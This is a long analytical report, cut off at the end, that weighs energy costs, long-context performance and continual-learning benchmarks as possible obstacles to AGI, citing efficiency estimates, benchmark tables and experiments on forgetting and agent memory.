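Epoch AI's *Leading ML hardware becomes 40% more energy-efficient each year* (2024) estimates this rate from leading AI chips. At that pace, a 200-fold improvement over the H100 would take about 16 years. Ho and colleagues' ceiling assumes that chips stay digital, keep memory separate from arithmetic and lose the energy stored in their wires and transistors as heat, so a different kind of hardware could exceed it.

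### Comparing chips with the brain

The textbook chapter *AGI Systems* argues that incremental improvements can't close the gap with the brain. As mentioned earlier, its main text puts the gap at a million times, but the inputs in a note give a much smaller one. The note assumes that the brain performs 10¹⁵ operations per second on 20 watts and that an H100 performs 1.98 × 10¹⁵ on 700 watts:

(10¹⁵ ÷ 20) ÷ (1.98 × 10¹⁵ ÷ 700) ≈ 18

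On these numbers, a chip could match the brain's computation using about 350 watts, not megawatts.

The weakest input is the brain's 10¹⁵ operations per second, because nobody knows what should count as an operation in a brain. The chapter gives the brain 10¹⁴ connections, each signaling at an effective rate of about once a second, so its figure of 10¹⁵ allows ten operations per signal. One or two might be enough if a signal only adds a weighted input to a total, but it might take thousands if the chemistry inside each neuron also does important processing. In a 2020 report for the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, Joseph Carlsmith judged it more likely than not that 10¹⁵ operations per second are enough to match what the brain can do. He put the chance of needing more than 10²¹ below 10%.

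The answer changes the comparison completely:

| Operations per second in the brain | Brain's efficiency compared with an H100 |
|---|---|
| 10¹³ | About a sixth |
| 10¹⁵ | 18 times |
| 10¹⁷ | 1,800 times |
| 6 × 10¹⁹ | 1 million times |
| 10²¹ | 18 million times |

The chip's figure is also too generous, because it is a peak rate for the chip alone. *AGI Systems* reports that chips do useful work at only 20–40% of their peak rate during training. According to Epoch AI's *AI energy use*, chips account for only about 40% of the power in an AI data centre. If chips run at 30% of their peak rate and draw 40% of the power, the 18-fold gap grows to roughly 150-fold.

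If chips kept improving by 40% a year, they would close an 18-fold gap in about nine years and a 150-fold gap in about 15. Even the 150-fold gap would be within Ho and colleagues' central estimate of the ceiling. Only a much larger gap would put the brain's efficiency clearly out of reach of conventional chips. The chapter's claim therefore depends on its million-fold figure, for which it gives no calculation.

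### Neuromorphic and reversible computing

*AGI Systems* proposes two kinds of alternative hardware. Neuromorphic chips are modeled on features of the brain. Some communicate in brief pulses, or spikes, so a unit uses little energy when it isn't sending any. Others place memory next to the circuits that do the arithmetic, which saves most of the energy needed to move data.

IBM reported in 2023 that its NorthPole chip classified 25 times as many images per joule as a GPU made with a comparable manufacturing process. NorthPole keeps its memory beside its arithmetic circuits but doesn't use spikes. Intel's Loihi 2 chip does use spikes, and in 2025 researchers ran a language model with 370 million weights on it, using about half the energy that similar transformers needed on a small GPU. DeepSeek V4 Pro has more than 4,000 times as many weights, so the result is weak evidence about systems of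 that size.

Specialising conventional chips has produced gains just as large. In 2015, the first version of Google's Tensor Processing Unit, a digital chip designed for neural networks, was 30 to 80 times as energy-efficient as the general-purpose processors and GPUs of the time, according to *AGI Systems*. A neuromorphic chip therefore has to beat specialised digital chips as well as GPUs.

Reversible computing could in principle get below the Landauer limit. A reversible circuit keeps enough intermediate results to run the calculation backwards, so it never erases information. It can also charge its wires slowly and recover most of the energy afterwards. It loses less energy when it runs more slowly, so matching the speed of an ordinary chip takes more circuits. Ho and colleagues left reversible designs out of their estimate because they would require a substantial redesign to keep signals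 synchronised. Demonstrations up to 2025 used small test circuits, not processors for large AI models.

Both approaches work at a small scale, but neither has come close to demonstrating a million-fold energy saving. If AGI needed a saving that large, energy would be a research problem.

### Energy per answer and per task

Measuring energy per completed task avoids having to count operations in the brain. The best published measurement is from Google, where Elsworth, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring the environmental impact of delivering AI at Google Scale*, recorded the power drawn by the machines behind the Gemini app. They included ordinary processors, spare machines kept ready for busy periods, and cooling. The median text prompt in May 2025 used 0.24 watt-hours (Wh), about as much as nine seconds of television. Counting only the active AI chips on heavily used machines gave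 0.10 Wh. Neither figure includes training.

Other estimates for ordinary chat are similar. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, gave 0.34 Wh for an average ChatGPT query in 2025 without explaining how the company had calculated it. In *Energy Use of AI Inference, Efficiency Pathways, and Test-Time Scaling*, Microsoft researchers Oviedo, Kazhamiaka and colleagues (2025) modelled large language models running on H100s and found a median of 0.31 Wh. They argue that widely cited earlier estimates were 4 to 20 times too high because those estimates ignored batching. A chip that serves many users together can fetch a weight once and use it for all of them, which spreads the large amount of energy needed to read memory across those users. *What you need to know about AI energy use*, an overview for Epoch AI (Ostrovsky, 2026), puts a 100-word message to a free chatbot at 0.6 Wh, including a share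 of the energy used to develop the model.

Long chains of thought use much more energy. Oviedo and colleagues' median rises to 3.91 Wh when the typical answer grows from 300 tokens to 5,000. *Where Does the Energy Go?* (2026) found that turning on extended thinking increased energy use by producing 21–75% more tokens per problem, while energy per token changed by less than 1%.

Agents are less efficient because they often work one step at a time and leave chips idle while a tool runs. In the same study, a sequential agent used 63 times as much energy per output token as a fully loaded server. Agents also reread a growing context at every step, and attention takes more computation as the context grows. *TokWatt* (Bahi, 2026), a database of 134 published estimates, puts one task delegated to a coding agent at about 150 Wh, with a range of 60 to 290 Wh. This is weak evidence because it comes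 from one user's logs and from guesses about how much energy rereading uses. The International Energy Agency estimates around 50 Wh for an agent request with reasoning, according to Our World in Data's article *How much energy do data centers and artificial intelligence use?* The agency's estimate covers only the energy used by the chips.

The agent used about 150 Wh on the task, as much as a human brain uses in seven and a half hours. That is about what a skilled person's brain would use if the task took a working day, and over seven times what it would use if the task took an hour. At the US household price that Bahi uses, 16.8 cents per kilowatt-hour, the agent's electricity costs about 2.5 cents.

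Even if a machine used far more energy, electricity would not make it too expensive. At the 2023 prices given by Ho and colleagues, an H100 cost $30,000, and the electricity to run it at full power for five years cost about $3,000. By the same figures, a megawatt's worth of H100s would cost roughly $980 an hour to own and $100 an hour to power. High prices for AI work, such as the tens of thousands of dollars for GPT-6 Astra's ARC-AGI-3 runs, therefore don't imply equally high electricity costs.

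The energy needed for a given answer has also fallen quickly. Elsworth and colleagues report that the energy used by Google's median prompt fell 33-fold in a year, far more than the 40% annual improvement in chips could explain. Better software, smaller models and fuller use of machines can all contribute, though the typical prompt may also have changed. Oviedo and colleagues expected improvements already in use or close to it to cut energy use by a further factor of 8 to 20. Hardware is also improving in ways that operations per joule don't capture. Epoch AI's *Our latest work* reports that capacity for running agents, which also takes account of memory and communication between chips, grew 4.6-fold in the year to late 2026, while raw computing capacity grew 2.6-fold.

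Total electricity demand could still limit how many people can use an AGI, even if it doesn't prevent anyone from building one. Bahi calculates that a billion people who each delegated ten coding tasks and asked for twenty short answers a day would draw 63 gigawatts (GW), about as much as all the world's data centres were expected to use in 2026. *Typical-query energy figures mislead institutional AI electricity demand* (2026) therefore recommends estimating demand from the number of users and the work they do.

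### Power for training

Training takes a lot of energy, but developers train a model once and can then run many copies of it. A human brain uses about 5 megawatt-hours in its first 30 years. The final training run of xAI's Grok 4, released in July 2025, used as much energy as a town of 4,000 Americans uses in a year, according to Ostrovsky. Experiments and abandoned models used additional energy.

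The power needed to train a frontier model has been doubling roughly every year. Ostrovsky writes that if this continues, a single run could need 10 GW by the end of the decade. The largest US power plant has a capacity of about 7 GW. Developers could spread this demand across several data centres by connecting them with fibre-optic cable and training one model across all of them.

*AGI Systems* estimates that training an AGI might take 122 megawatts for a year. The estimate has a speculative basis, but the first phase of a single Meta data centre, due in early 2028, will have 14 times that capacity.

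Efficiency gains account for only part of the growth in computing capacity. Epoch AI reports that the record for computing capacity at one site has doubled every seven months, and the record for power capacity has doubled every 10 months since mid-2024. Over a year, that means 3.3 times the computing capacity and 2.3 times the power, so each watt supports about 1.4 times as much computing. This fits the 40% annual improvement in chips' energy efficiency. If the supply of power stopped growing, developers would still gain computing capacity, but much more slowly.

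Forecasts of supply differ. The IEA reports in *Data centre electricity use surged in 2025* that data centres used 17% more electricity that year. It expects their consumption to double by 2030 and that of AI-focused data centres to triple, which means growth of about 25% a year over five years. It also describes shortages of gas turbines, transformers and grid connections. Ostrovsky instead extends the recent trend and gets 100 GW for US AI data centres alone by the end of the decade, close to the 120 GW that all US industry averaged in 2025. The world's AI data centres had a capacity of about 30 GW at the end of 2025.

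Ostrovsky expects American power supply to keep up with demand, mainly because companies that can afford the chips can also afford the power. xAI used gas turbines to bring a 140-megawatt data centre online in 122 days. If data centres could cut their annual consumption by just 0.25%, all of it at times of peak demand, the US grid would have room for another 76 GW of load. Nobody has shown that they can do this at scale. The bottlenecks the IEA identifies involve construction and permits, so they could delay AGI but don't rule it out.

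### Ord's calculation

One argument that scaling will run out of energy concerns reinforcement learning, which trains a model by rewarding its successful attempts to solve problems. In *How Well Does RL Scale?* (October 2025), the Oxford philosopher Toby Ord compared two ways of improving a reasoning model: giving it more of this training and letting it think for longer.

His main evidence was a pair of charts that OpenAI published with its first reasoning model, o1. On a mathematics competition, using 100 times as much computing power to answer the questions raised the score from about 20% to 80%. Using 100 times as much for reinforcement learning raised it only from about 33% to 66%. That is roughly half the gain, so going from 20% to 80% through training would take 10,000 times as much computing power. The score of OpenAI's next reasoning model, o3, fitted the pattern, rising from about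 26% to 88% over a 10,000-fold increase in training computing power.

Ord then estimated the cost of an improvement as large as the one from GPT-3 to GPT-4:

1. Each earlier step between GPT generations took about 100 times as much computing power for the initial training on text.
2. Two earlier studies suggested that a model would need about 1,000 times as much thinking to get the same benefit.
3. Reinforcement learning needs twice as many factors of ten as thinking, so it would take a million-fold increase.

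Companies had already increased the computing power used for reinforcement learning about a million-fold, but it started so low that the total used for training at most doubled. By July 2025, xAI appeared to be using as much computing power for reinforcement learning on Grok 4 as for the initial training. Another million-fold increase would therefore multiply the total by about a million. Ord calculated that this would take a million data centres the size of xAI's and five years of the world's electricity.

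The result assumes that the slope stays the same and that nobody finds a better method. A month later, in *How Well Does Reinforcement Learning Scale?*, Ord added a labelled version of OpenAI's chart that confirmed his reading of the scale. He also allowed for "another jump or two" in reasoning beyond GPT-5, having first expected perhaps one.

Epoch AI's *How persistent is the inference cost burden?* (2026) agrees that longer thinking is often the cheaper way to improve results, but calls the data on reinforcement learning thin. It cites smaller experiments in which a better training method more than doubled the slope. Doubling the slope halves the number of tenfold increases needed, so Ord's million-fold increase would become a thousand-fold one. The energy needed would fall from five years of the world's electricity to less than two days' worth, or about 16 GW for a year. That power is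 half the world's AI capacity at the end of 2025, and not far above the 10 GW training runs that Ostrovsky considers possible by 2030.

Better methods don't remove every limit. *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs*, a 2025 study based on more than 400,000 GPU-hours of experiments, fitted its results with S-shaped curves, on which gains eventually level off. Extrapolating in a straight line could therefore also make reinforcement learning look more promising than it is.

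Epoch AI also replies to Ord's concern that longer thinking makes every use of a model more expensive. It estimates that the cost of reaching a given level of performance falls by a factor of very roughly 5 to 10 each year. On FrontierMath, a set of difficult mathematics problems, a score of about 27% took 43 million output tokens in April 2025 and 5 million that December. The newer tokens cost more, so the total cost fell about threefold in eight months. The estimate of the overall trend may be too optimistic, because small models trained to imitate larger ones tend to do better on benchmarks than in other work.

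Ord calculated that one training method would become unaffordable if its efficiency didn't improve. *AI won't achieve general intelligence through scaling*, a November 2025 forum post, uses this calculation to argue that scaling up to AGI is "physically impossible". That goes further than Ord's claim, since no law of physics fixes the method's efficiency. The post also argues that scaling can't make up for AI systems learning much more slowly than people. But if people do learn that much faster, more efficient methods are physically possible.

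## Experiments on long contexts

Processing long contexts takes a lot of computing power, but there is no known proof that a model with enough of it can't use them well. Experiments are needed to measure how well models use them in practice.

Developers decide how many tokens a model accepts, but only testing can show how long a text can get before the model does noticeably worse than on a short one. Accepted lengths have converged on about a million tokens. According to *Long Context Benchmarks* (2026), Google reached a million with Gemini 1.5 Pro in February 2024, and Anthropic and OpenAI were offering that length in their main products by March 2026. Artificial Analysis' *Claude Fable 5.2 (max)* lists a million tokens for that model, and TrustList's *GPT-6.2 Astra* lists 1.05 million, of which up to 922,000 can be input.

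### What the tests measure

In the easiest test, a model must answer a question about one fact, the "needle", hidden in a long stretch of unrelated text. The model can pass by looking for words that the question and the fact share.

In MRCR (multi-round co-reference resolution), the needles are several nearly identical requests in a long artificial conversation, and the model has to reproduce the answer to one of them. LLM Stats' *OpenAI-MRCR* gives the example "Return the 2nd poem about tapirs". Searching for "tapirs" finds every candidate, so the model also has to keep track of their order.

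Other tests remove the wording shared by the question and the passage that answers it. If the text mentions that Anna lives beside the Colosseum and the question asks who lives in Rome, the model has to connect the Colosseum with Rome itself. *Context Length Alone Hurts LLM Performance Despite Perfect Retrieval* (Du, Tian and colleagues, 2025) cites earlier work in which models often retrieved facts less reliably when the question and the passage had few words in common.

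The most demanding tests require reasoning over the whole text. GraphWalks fills the context window with a list of links between labelled points. Some questions ask for every point that links to a given one, which takes one search. Others ask which points are a certain number of links away, so the model has to search again from each point it finds.

### Facts in the middle

In *Lost in the Middle* (2023), Nelson Liu and colleagues reported the best-known early weakness in how models use long contexts. They gave models a question and a set of documents, only one of which contained the answer, and moved that document to different positions. According to the summary in *Lost in the Middle, and In-Between* (2024), accuracy was lowest when the answer was in the middle and higher when it was near the beginning or the end.

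*HELMET* (October 2024) found a different pattern when it placed facts at six depths in texts of up to 128,000 tokens. Models generally did best with facts near the end, and on long inputs they often did better with a fact in the middle than with one at the start.

Another remedy required changing only the training data. *Make Your LLM Fully Utilize the Context* (2024) suggests that ordinary training had never taught models that the crucial sentence could be anywhere in the context. The researchers trained a small Mistral model on artificial questions whose answers depended on passages of about 128 tokens, hidden in contexts of 4,000 to 32,000 tokens. In their tests, the new model largely overcame the problem.

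### Finding several similar facts

MRCR scores at context lengths near a million tokens rose quickly but unevenly in 2026. The table lists eight-needle results roughly in order of release. The first four come from AI Insight Log's *Opus 4.6 Unlocks Full 1M‑Token Context*, the next two from CodingFleet, and the last two from OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra*.

| Model | Score near a million tokens |
|---|---|
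| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 18.5% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 78.3% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 25.9% |
| GPT-5.4 | 36.6% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 32.2% |
| GPT-5.5 | 74.0% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 73.8% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 96.3% |

The scores for the last three models cover texts of 512,000 to a million tokens, so they may slightly overstate performance. Even so, the length of text a model accepted was clearly a poor guide to how well it performed. Google had offered a million-token context for two years when Gemini 3.1 Pro got a third of Opus 4.6's score.

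In early 2026, Anthropic had a method that worked and its rivals didn't, which is among the clearest signs of an engineering problem. OpenAI soon caught up. Anthropic's score then fell by more than half with Opus 4.7, a drop that CodingFleet describes as a deliberate trade-off for honesty. If that is right, Anthropic gave up an ability it already knew how to produce.

GPT-5.6 Sol scored 91.5% on texts of 256,000 to 512,000 tokens and GPT-6 Astra scored 100%, so the test can't measure further progress at that length. GPT-6.2 Astra, Claude Fable 5.2 and Gemini 4 are newer than GPT-6 Astra, and OpenAI's table has no MRCR scores for any Claude or Gemini model. The 96.3% is therefore a minimum for what the best models could do in December 2026, and it doesn't show which of them is ahead.

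The long-context section of Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) reports a coding test for Claude Fable 5.1 instead. In ProgramBench, an agent receives a compiled program and its documentation, and must write code that behaves the same way. Fable 5.1 passed 87.6% of the hidden checks, in sessions that used up to the full million tokens. This test is closer to real work than looking for poems about tapirs, but it doesn't isolate the effect of length, because a model can fail for many other reasons.

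### When finding the facts is not enough

Du and colleagues tested whether models fail on long texts only because they can't find the relevant part. They took short problems and inserted up to 30,000 tokens of unrelated essays between the information needed and the question. Separately, they asked the models to recite the information and the question word for word. At 30,000 tokens, a small open model, Llama-3.1-8B, recited 970 of 1,000 multiple-choice problems perfectly, but its accuracy at answering them was 24.2% lower than without the essays.

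Scores still fell when the researchers replaced the essays with blank spaces, so distraction wasn't the whole explanation. They then blocked attention to the filler, so the model drew on the same tokens as in the short version, only further apart. Llama's accuracy at adding three numbers from a list still dropped from 97% to 47%, and its score on a coding test from 57.3% to 7.3%.

With the filler blocked, the only remaining difference was the position of each token, which the network also uses. Du and colleagues link the drop to a bias towards certain positions that models learn in training. If a model gets little practice connecting distant tokens during training, more training on long texts might fix much of the problem.

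The commercial models mostly lost less accuracy. With 30,000 tokens of blank space, GPT-4o still added the numbers perfectly but lost seven points on school mathematics problems, while Gemini 2.0 gained six on the same problems. Claude's score on the multiple-choice questions fell from 82.2% to 14.6%, but its results need caution because the table gives it the same scores for adding as for coding at every length, which looks like a copying error. The researchers didn't test recitation in the commercial models, so they demonstrated near-perfect retrieval only for two small open models.

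Much newer models also find facts better than they combine them. Agentpedia quotes Anthropic's GraphWalks scores for Claude Mythos 5, the version of Fable 5 with fewer safeguards. At a million tokens, it scored 97.5 out of 100 on questions that need a single search but 79.4 on those that need repeated searches, down from 91.1 at 256,000 tokens. The older Claude Opus 4.8 scored 85.9 on repeated searches at 256,000 tokens and 68.1 at a million. The gap between models is similar in size to the gap between lengths, which suggests that ordinary model development is reducing the problem.

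### CL-bench and learning from the text

A model may find every relevant sentence and still fail to apply an unfamiliar rule. *CL-bench* (Dou, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested this with 1,899 tasks written by experts. It is separate from the similarly named Continual Learning Bench, which tests whether systems improve over a sequence of tasks.

Each CL-bench task comes with a text that contains all the knowledge needed to solve it. Some texts set out the laws of an invented country or the rules of a new programming language. Others alter real facts or draw on obscure technical manuals. Without these texts, one model solved less than 1% of the tasks, so its knowledge from training was almost no help.

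Ten leading models from around the end of 2025 solved an average of 17.2% of the tasks. The best, GPT-5.1, solved 23.7%. The average was 11.8% on tasks that involved finding a law in experimental data or working inside a simulated environment.

Input length explains only part of this. Models did worse on longer inputs, and Claude Opus 4.5's score fell by more than 20 points between the shortest and longest inputs. But the average input was 10,400 tokens, a small fraction of what these models accept.

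In one task, a user asks for an urgent drone delivery of hazardous material and tells the model to use a nonexistent command to skip the safety checks. Gemini 3 Pro correctly refused to use the command, but the alternative it wrote left out the mandatory airspace clearance request described in the manual and didn't fill in the drone's number or the destination. The response met only two of the four criteria, so it got no credit.

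This all-or-nothing scoring may make the results look worse than they are. A task has 16.6 criteria on average. If a model met each one independently with probability p, it would solve about p^16.6 of the tasks, so a score of 23.7% would correspond to meeting about 92% of the criteria. The criteria probably aren't independent, but a low score is compatible with answers that are mostly right. In real work, though, a mostly right answer may still be useless, such as a drone plan without airspace clearance.

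Neither more reasoning nor a newer model reliably solved the problem. Raising GPT-5.1's reasoning effort from low to high increased its score from 21.2% to 23.7%, and GPT-5.2 scored 5.6 points lower than GPT-5.1. *Agentic Context Learning with Self-Discovered Specification* (July 2026) reported that twelve existing methods did little better than giving the model the whole text. It also traced 95.5% of about 17,500 requirements to the supplied material, usually to an explicit statement.

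Dou and colleagues conclude that better context learning is "not simply an engineering optimization", but their first proposal is to train models on documents full of new knowledge, with tasks that depend on that knowledge. This is a known kind of method, much like the remedy for models missing facts in the middle of a long context, and the only thing missing may be the data. Their scores can't show whether such training works, because they come from a single generation of models, now about a year old.

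### Workarounds and what they lose

A harness can keep contexts short by choosing what to include, and one reason to do so is cost. TrustList reports that GPT-6.2 Astra's input price doubles to $16 per million tokens when a request exceeds 272,000 tokens, so filling the 922,000-token limit costs nearly $15 before any discount for reused text.

As a remedy, Du and colleagues have the model recite the relevant information, then solve the problem in a fresh context that contains only the recitation and the question. On school mathematics problems with about 26,000 tokens of filler, this raised a small Mistral model's score from 35.5% to 66.7%. The method also added almost six points when there was no filler, so not all of the gain came from shortening the context. It fails if the model leaves something out of the recitation.

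**Retrieval** selects text before the model runs. The harness cuts the documents into passages and converts each into a list of numbers, so that passages with similar meanings get similar lists. It then converts the question the same way and puts only the closest passages into the context window. The search might miss a definition twenty pages earlier that changes what a passage means, and the model then has to answer without it. Retrieval is also poor at questions about a whole collection. If someone asks which of 5,000 contracts lack a termination clause, the search has no passage to match, because the answer depends on text that is missing. Fetching more passages reduces the misses, but Du and colleagues cite studies in which results levelled off or got worse as the number of documents grew.

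**Compaction** replaces older material with a model-written summary each time the context window fills up. The summary has to omit details before anyone knows which ones will matter. OpenAI says the losses can include why a fix failed or how a component behaves. The losses also compound. If each summary kept 90% of the important details, only about 35% would survive ten rounds.

OpenAI's coding tool, Codex, can now avoid this repeated compression. GPT-6 Astra keeps notes from one context window to the next and can search the earlier windows, so it can recover a test result that its notes left out. This loses much less information than a summary, provided the model searches when it needs to. Managing context well can also matter on tasks that aren't mainly about long texts, as GPT-6 Astra's two scores on ARC-AGI-3 showed.

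**Recursive processing** lets a model call copies of itself. The harness stores the text outside the context window, and the model writes code to divide it up. Each copy reads one part and returns a short answer, which the first model combines with the others or uses to choose what to read next. The copies can read every token carefully in a short context, but they may miss contradictions between clauses in different parts because no copy reads the whole text. Dividing a text into 20 parts creates 190 pairs of parts, so checking every pair would cancel much of the saving in computation.

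The copies also depend on their instructions. In one harness that Anthropic tested on ProgramBench, a lead agent could start any number of helpers, and each helper saw only the lead's instructions, not the original task. This setup still had a higher final score than a single agent and reached a given score sooner, but it used more tokens. Unlike copies that only read and report, these helpers could message each other.

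### Research or engineering

Finding facts in a long text is an engineering problem, and developers have nearly solved it on the available tests. Combining many facts across a million tokens is probably an engineering problem too, because scores are rising and the difficulty likely comes partly from how models are trained. AGI also doesn't require perfection at this task, since few people could follow thousands of links between facts in their heads.

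Learning new rules from a text is the part of long-context work that might still need a new idea. The CL-bench results are too old to show whether it does. The twelve failed methods are weaker evidence than they seem, because they were compared with putting the full text in the prompt, not with training a large model specifically for this task. The case for a research problem would be much stronger if models trained that way still missed rules stated plainly in a 10,000-token manual.

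## Experiments on learning after deployment

A model that learns a rule from a manual in its context window loses the rule when the harness clears the window. Continual learning would let the model keep what it learned, either by changing its weights or by saving notes that the harness reloads later. Experiments in 2026 improved performance with both methods, but they tested notes mainly on large commercial models and weight changes only on smaller open models, so the results are hard to compare.

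### Why new training overwrites old abilities

Training on something new can damage old abilities because the same weights serve many purposes. A network with only two weights, whose output is w₁x₁ + w₂x₂, is enough to show how. It has to learn two tasks:

- task A: inputs 1 and 1 should give 2
- task B: inputs 1 and 0 should give 3

Suppose training on A sets both weights to 1. The network then outputs 1 on B, so training on B raises w₁ to 3. It does not change w₂, because B multiplies it by zero. The network now gets B right but outputs 4 on A, twice the correct answer.

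The network can solve both tasks with weights of 3 and −1. Training on B alone doesn't find those weights, because the error on B contains no information about A. Replay restores that information by mixing in old examples. If the network corrects its answer on A by shifting both weights equally, and then corrects B again, its error on A falls from 2 to 1. Each further round halves the error, to about 0.002 after ten rounds.

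Ma, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Why Constrained Updates Still Forget*, measured forgetting in Mistral-7B, an open language model, with and without replay. They picked 23 questions, mostly about following formatting instructions, that the model answered correctly, and then trained it to label the sentiment of a text with a code. Its accuracy on the old questions fell from 100% to 5.43%. When they used replay, adding about one old example for every nine new ones, accuracy on the old questions was 97.83%, and the model learned the new task just as well.

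Replay was less effective on 120 further questions with stricter scoring, where it preserved 73.96% of the correct answers, compared with 3.65% without it. When the model learned to label sentiment in ordinary words instead of codes, replay did worse than plain training on these questions, preserving 90.42% of the answers rather than 99.38%, although it still helped on the original 23.

Ma and colleagues also tried adjusting each update to avoid raising the error on a sample of old questions. The model kept between 7% and 98% of its original answers, depending on how they applied this constraint. The constraint can fail because it relies on the slope of the error at one setting of the weights, and the slope changes as the weights move. Small increases in error that it doesn't prevent can add up over many updates.

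Replay is also limited in practice because a company can't retrain a model on trillions of tokens of old text every time it learns something new. The company has to choose a sample, which may not represent every ability worth keeping.

### Loss of plasticity

A network can also lose its ability to learn new tasks, a problem called loss of plasticity. This lowers scores on the newest task, while forgetting lowers scores on old ones, and a network can have either problem without the other.

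In *Loss of plasticity in deep continual learning* (2024), Shibhansh Dohare, Richard Sutton and colleagues built a long series of tasks from ImageNet, a collection of photographs in a thousand categories. Each task was to tell two categories apart. The network kept its weights from one task to the next but was tested only on the current pair, so forgetting earlier pairs did not lower its score. Its accuracy still fell from 89% on an early task to 77% on the 2,000th, about the same as that of a network with no hidden layers.

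Part of the explanation is that some units stop working. A common type of unit outputs zero whenever the weighted sum of its inputs is negative. If training makes that sum negative for every input, the unit always outputs zero. Small changes to its weights then don't affect the error, so backpropagation never adjusts them again.

Dohare and colleagues' remedy, continual backpropagation, keeps a running estimate of how much each hidden unit contributes. It periodically gives one of the least useful units new random incoming weights. It also sets the unit's outgoing weights to zero, so the replacement doesn't immediately change the network's output, and doesn't replace the unit again until it has had time to learn. With this method, the network kept its ability to learn through thousands of tasks.

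The result is only indirect evidence about language models, which are far larger than the networks tested. The remedy only replaces units, so it does not protect old knowledge. Companies can also restore plasticity by training a new model from scratch, which they already do from time to time. Loss of plasticity would matter most for a single model meant to keep learning for many years.

### Measuring improvement from experience

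A high score on a series of tasks may reflect ability that a system had from the start. *Continual Learning Bench* (Asawa, Glaze and colleagues, 2026) therefore uses tasks with a hidden structure that a system can't know from its training but can discover as it works. In one task, an agent answers 40 questions about an unfamiliar database of product reviews. The table names are cryptic, and prices are in cents for electronics but in dollars for other product groups. The agent may run up to 15 exploratory queries per question, and its reward is the share it leaves unused. Halfway through, a migration renames tables and changes formats, so some of what the agent has learned becomes wrong.

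The public leaderboard, Snorkel AI's *Continual Learning Bench*, lists 301 problems in six fields:

| Field | Problems | What the system can discover |
|---|---|---|
| Databases | 40 questions | How the database names and stores things |
| Software engineering | 19 bug reports and requests | How one body of code fits together |
| Radio monitoring | 90 scans | Which transmitters exist, including silent ones |
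| Patient survival | 20 clinical studies | How differently coded studies relate |
| Poker | 120 hands | The flaws in a fixed opponent's strategy |
| Sales forecasting | 12 forecasts | How sales grow at each store |

Each system attempts the problems with its earlier experience and again without it. The difference is the gain:

gain = reward with experience − reward without experience

To compare fields, Asawa and colleagues divide the average gain by the largest possible gain, which is the maximum reward minus the average reward without experience. For example, if the maximum reward is 1 and a system averages 0.40 without experience and 0.55 with it, the system has gained 0.15 out of a possible 0.60, or 25%.

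The simplest system keeps the whole history in the context window. Others keep a notepad, extract memories and look up the most relevant ones (Mem0), or maintain a playbook of lessons (ACE). Claude Code, Anthropic's coding harness, summarises the history when it gets long. The table shows the share of the available gain that some of these systems captured, in June 2026 and on the leaderboard in late November.

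| System | June | November | Cost per run |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full history, Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 25.4% | 24.1% | $30 |
| Claude Code, Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 23.9% | 24.1% | $39 |
| Mem0, GPT-5.4 | 20.2% | 22.4% | $18 |
| Full history, GPT-5.4 | 20.1% | 18.9% | $18 |
| Full history, Claude Opus 4.7 | 19.5% | 19.5% | $50 |
| Notepad, Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 18.2% | 18.2% | $32 |
| Full history, Gemini 3 Flash | 16.4% | 15.5% | $8 |
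| ACE, GPT-5.4 | 8.6% | 7.7% | $63 |
| Full history, Gemini 3.1 Pro | 6.2% | 3.6% | $15 |

Asawa and colleagues conclude that plain context beats dedicated memory systems. This is true of total reward, where full-history systems take the first two places, but less clear for gain. With GPT-5.4, Mem0 matched full history in June and was ahead by November, and the June margins of error were wide, at 5.9 and 9.1 points. The memory systems showed no reliable advantage, and ACE did much worse while costing twice as much as anything else except Opus 4.7 and Claude Code.

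A model's general ability was a poor predictor of how much it learned. Opus 4.7 gained less than the smaller Sonnet 4.6, and Gemini 3.1 Pro gained less than half as much as Gemini 3 Flash.

The agents often held on to early mistakes even when feedback contradicted them, or generalized too much from the latest problem. No system learned much in the patient-survival task. Experts had judged the task's structure learnable, but nobody had yet published human results on the benchmark, and Snorkel AI was still preparing a human baseline for some tasks. A gain of a quarter of the theoretical maximum could therefore be a larger share of what a person would gain.

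The models tested are also old. The November leaderboard had the same 12 systems as the June paper, although Snorkel AI listed results for GPT-6.2 Astra and Claude Fable 5.2 on other benchmarks. Newer models might do considerably better, since GPT-6 Astra scored 98.6% on ARC-AGI-3, another test of learning in an unfamiliar environment.

### Agents that learn through notes

*Continual Learning Exam* (October 2026) tests somewhat newer models on professional work. It has 120 tasks, each with five levels, and an agent has to pass one level to reach the next. In one task, a chip team is using an outdated processor design. The agent first lists which later bug fixes affect the chip, then diagnoses a faulty counter, adapts the fixes to the old design, does a security review and writes corrections for customers. Each level draws on earlier ones.

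All 17 systems kept their weights fixed and carried notes and skills forward. The best, Claude Opus 5 in Claude Code, passed 47.67% of the levels and finished 23.3% of the tasks, even with feedback and a second attempt after each failure. A submission passed only if it met every item on its checklist, which averaged 27 items.

The median system passed the first level in 62.5% of tasks and all five levels in 8.33%. A system with an independent 62.5% chance of passing each level would pass all five 9.5% of the time, so the drop alone doesn't show a failure to build on experience. Later levels also had longer checklists, so some learning may have offset the greater difficulty. *Continual Learning Exam* doesn't include the comparison needed to separate learning from ability, which is another run with the harness's notes erased before each task.

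It does show that the harness affects scores. With the same six models and two attempts per agent, Hermes-Agent averaged 28.17% and OpenClaw 16.75%. The difference may come from memory or from something else, such as how each harness handles tools.

In *Learning on the Job*, Tablan, Taylor and Bernhem (2026) isolated the effect of notes more directly, though they were testing their own company's memory system. Their agent serves simulated bank customers and has to find the rules in about 700 policy documents. After each attempt, it writes a lesson in the form "when this happens, do that", which it can look up later. The comparison agent searches the same documents but remembers nothing between attempts. Each of the 97 tasks came up four times.

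Mistral Large's success rate was 1.6 times that of the comparison agent when the notes drew only on whether each attempt had succeeded, and 2.6 times when the agent also received the correct sequence of actions after a failure. These corrections raised Claude Sonnet 5's success rate from 24.8% to 39.7%.

Much of this could be remembering answers rather than improving at banking, because the tasks repeated and the corrections contained their solutions. Even with those solutions, Mistral Large completed only 22 of the 84 tasks that the comparison agent had never solved. A better test would use new requests governed by the same rules.

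One advantage of notes over changes to weights is that a different model can use them. Mistral Large gained 22.4 points from reading Sonnet 5's notes, and Sonnet 5 gained 6.6 points from reading Mistral Large's.

### Ways of changing the weights

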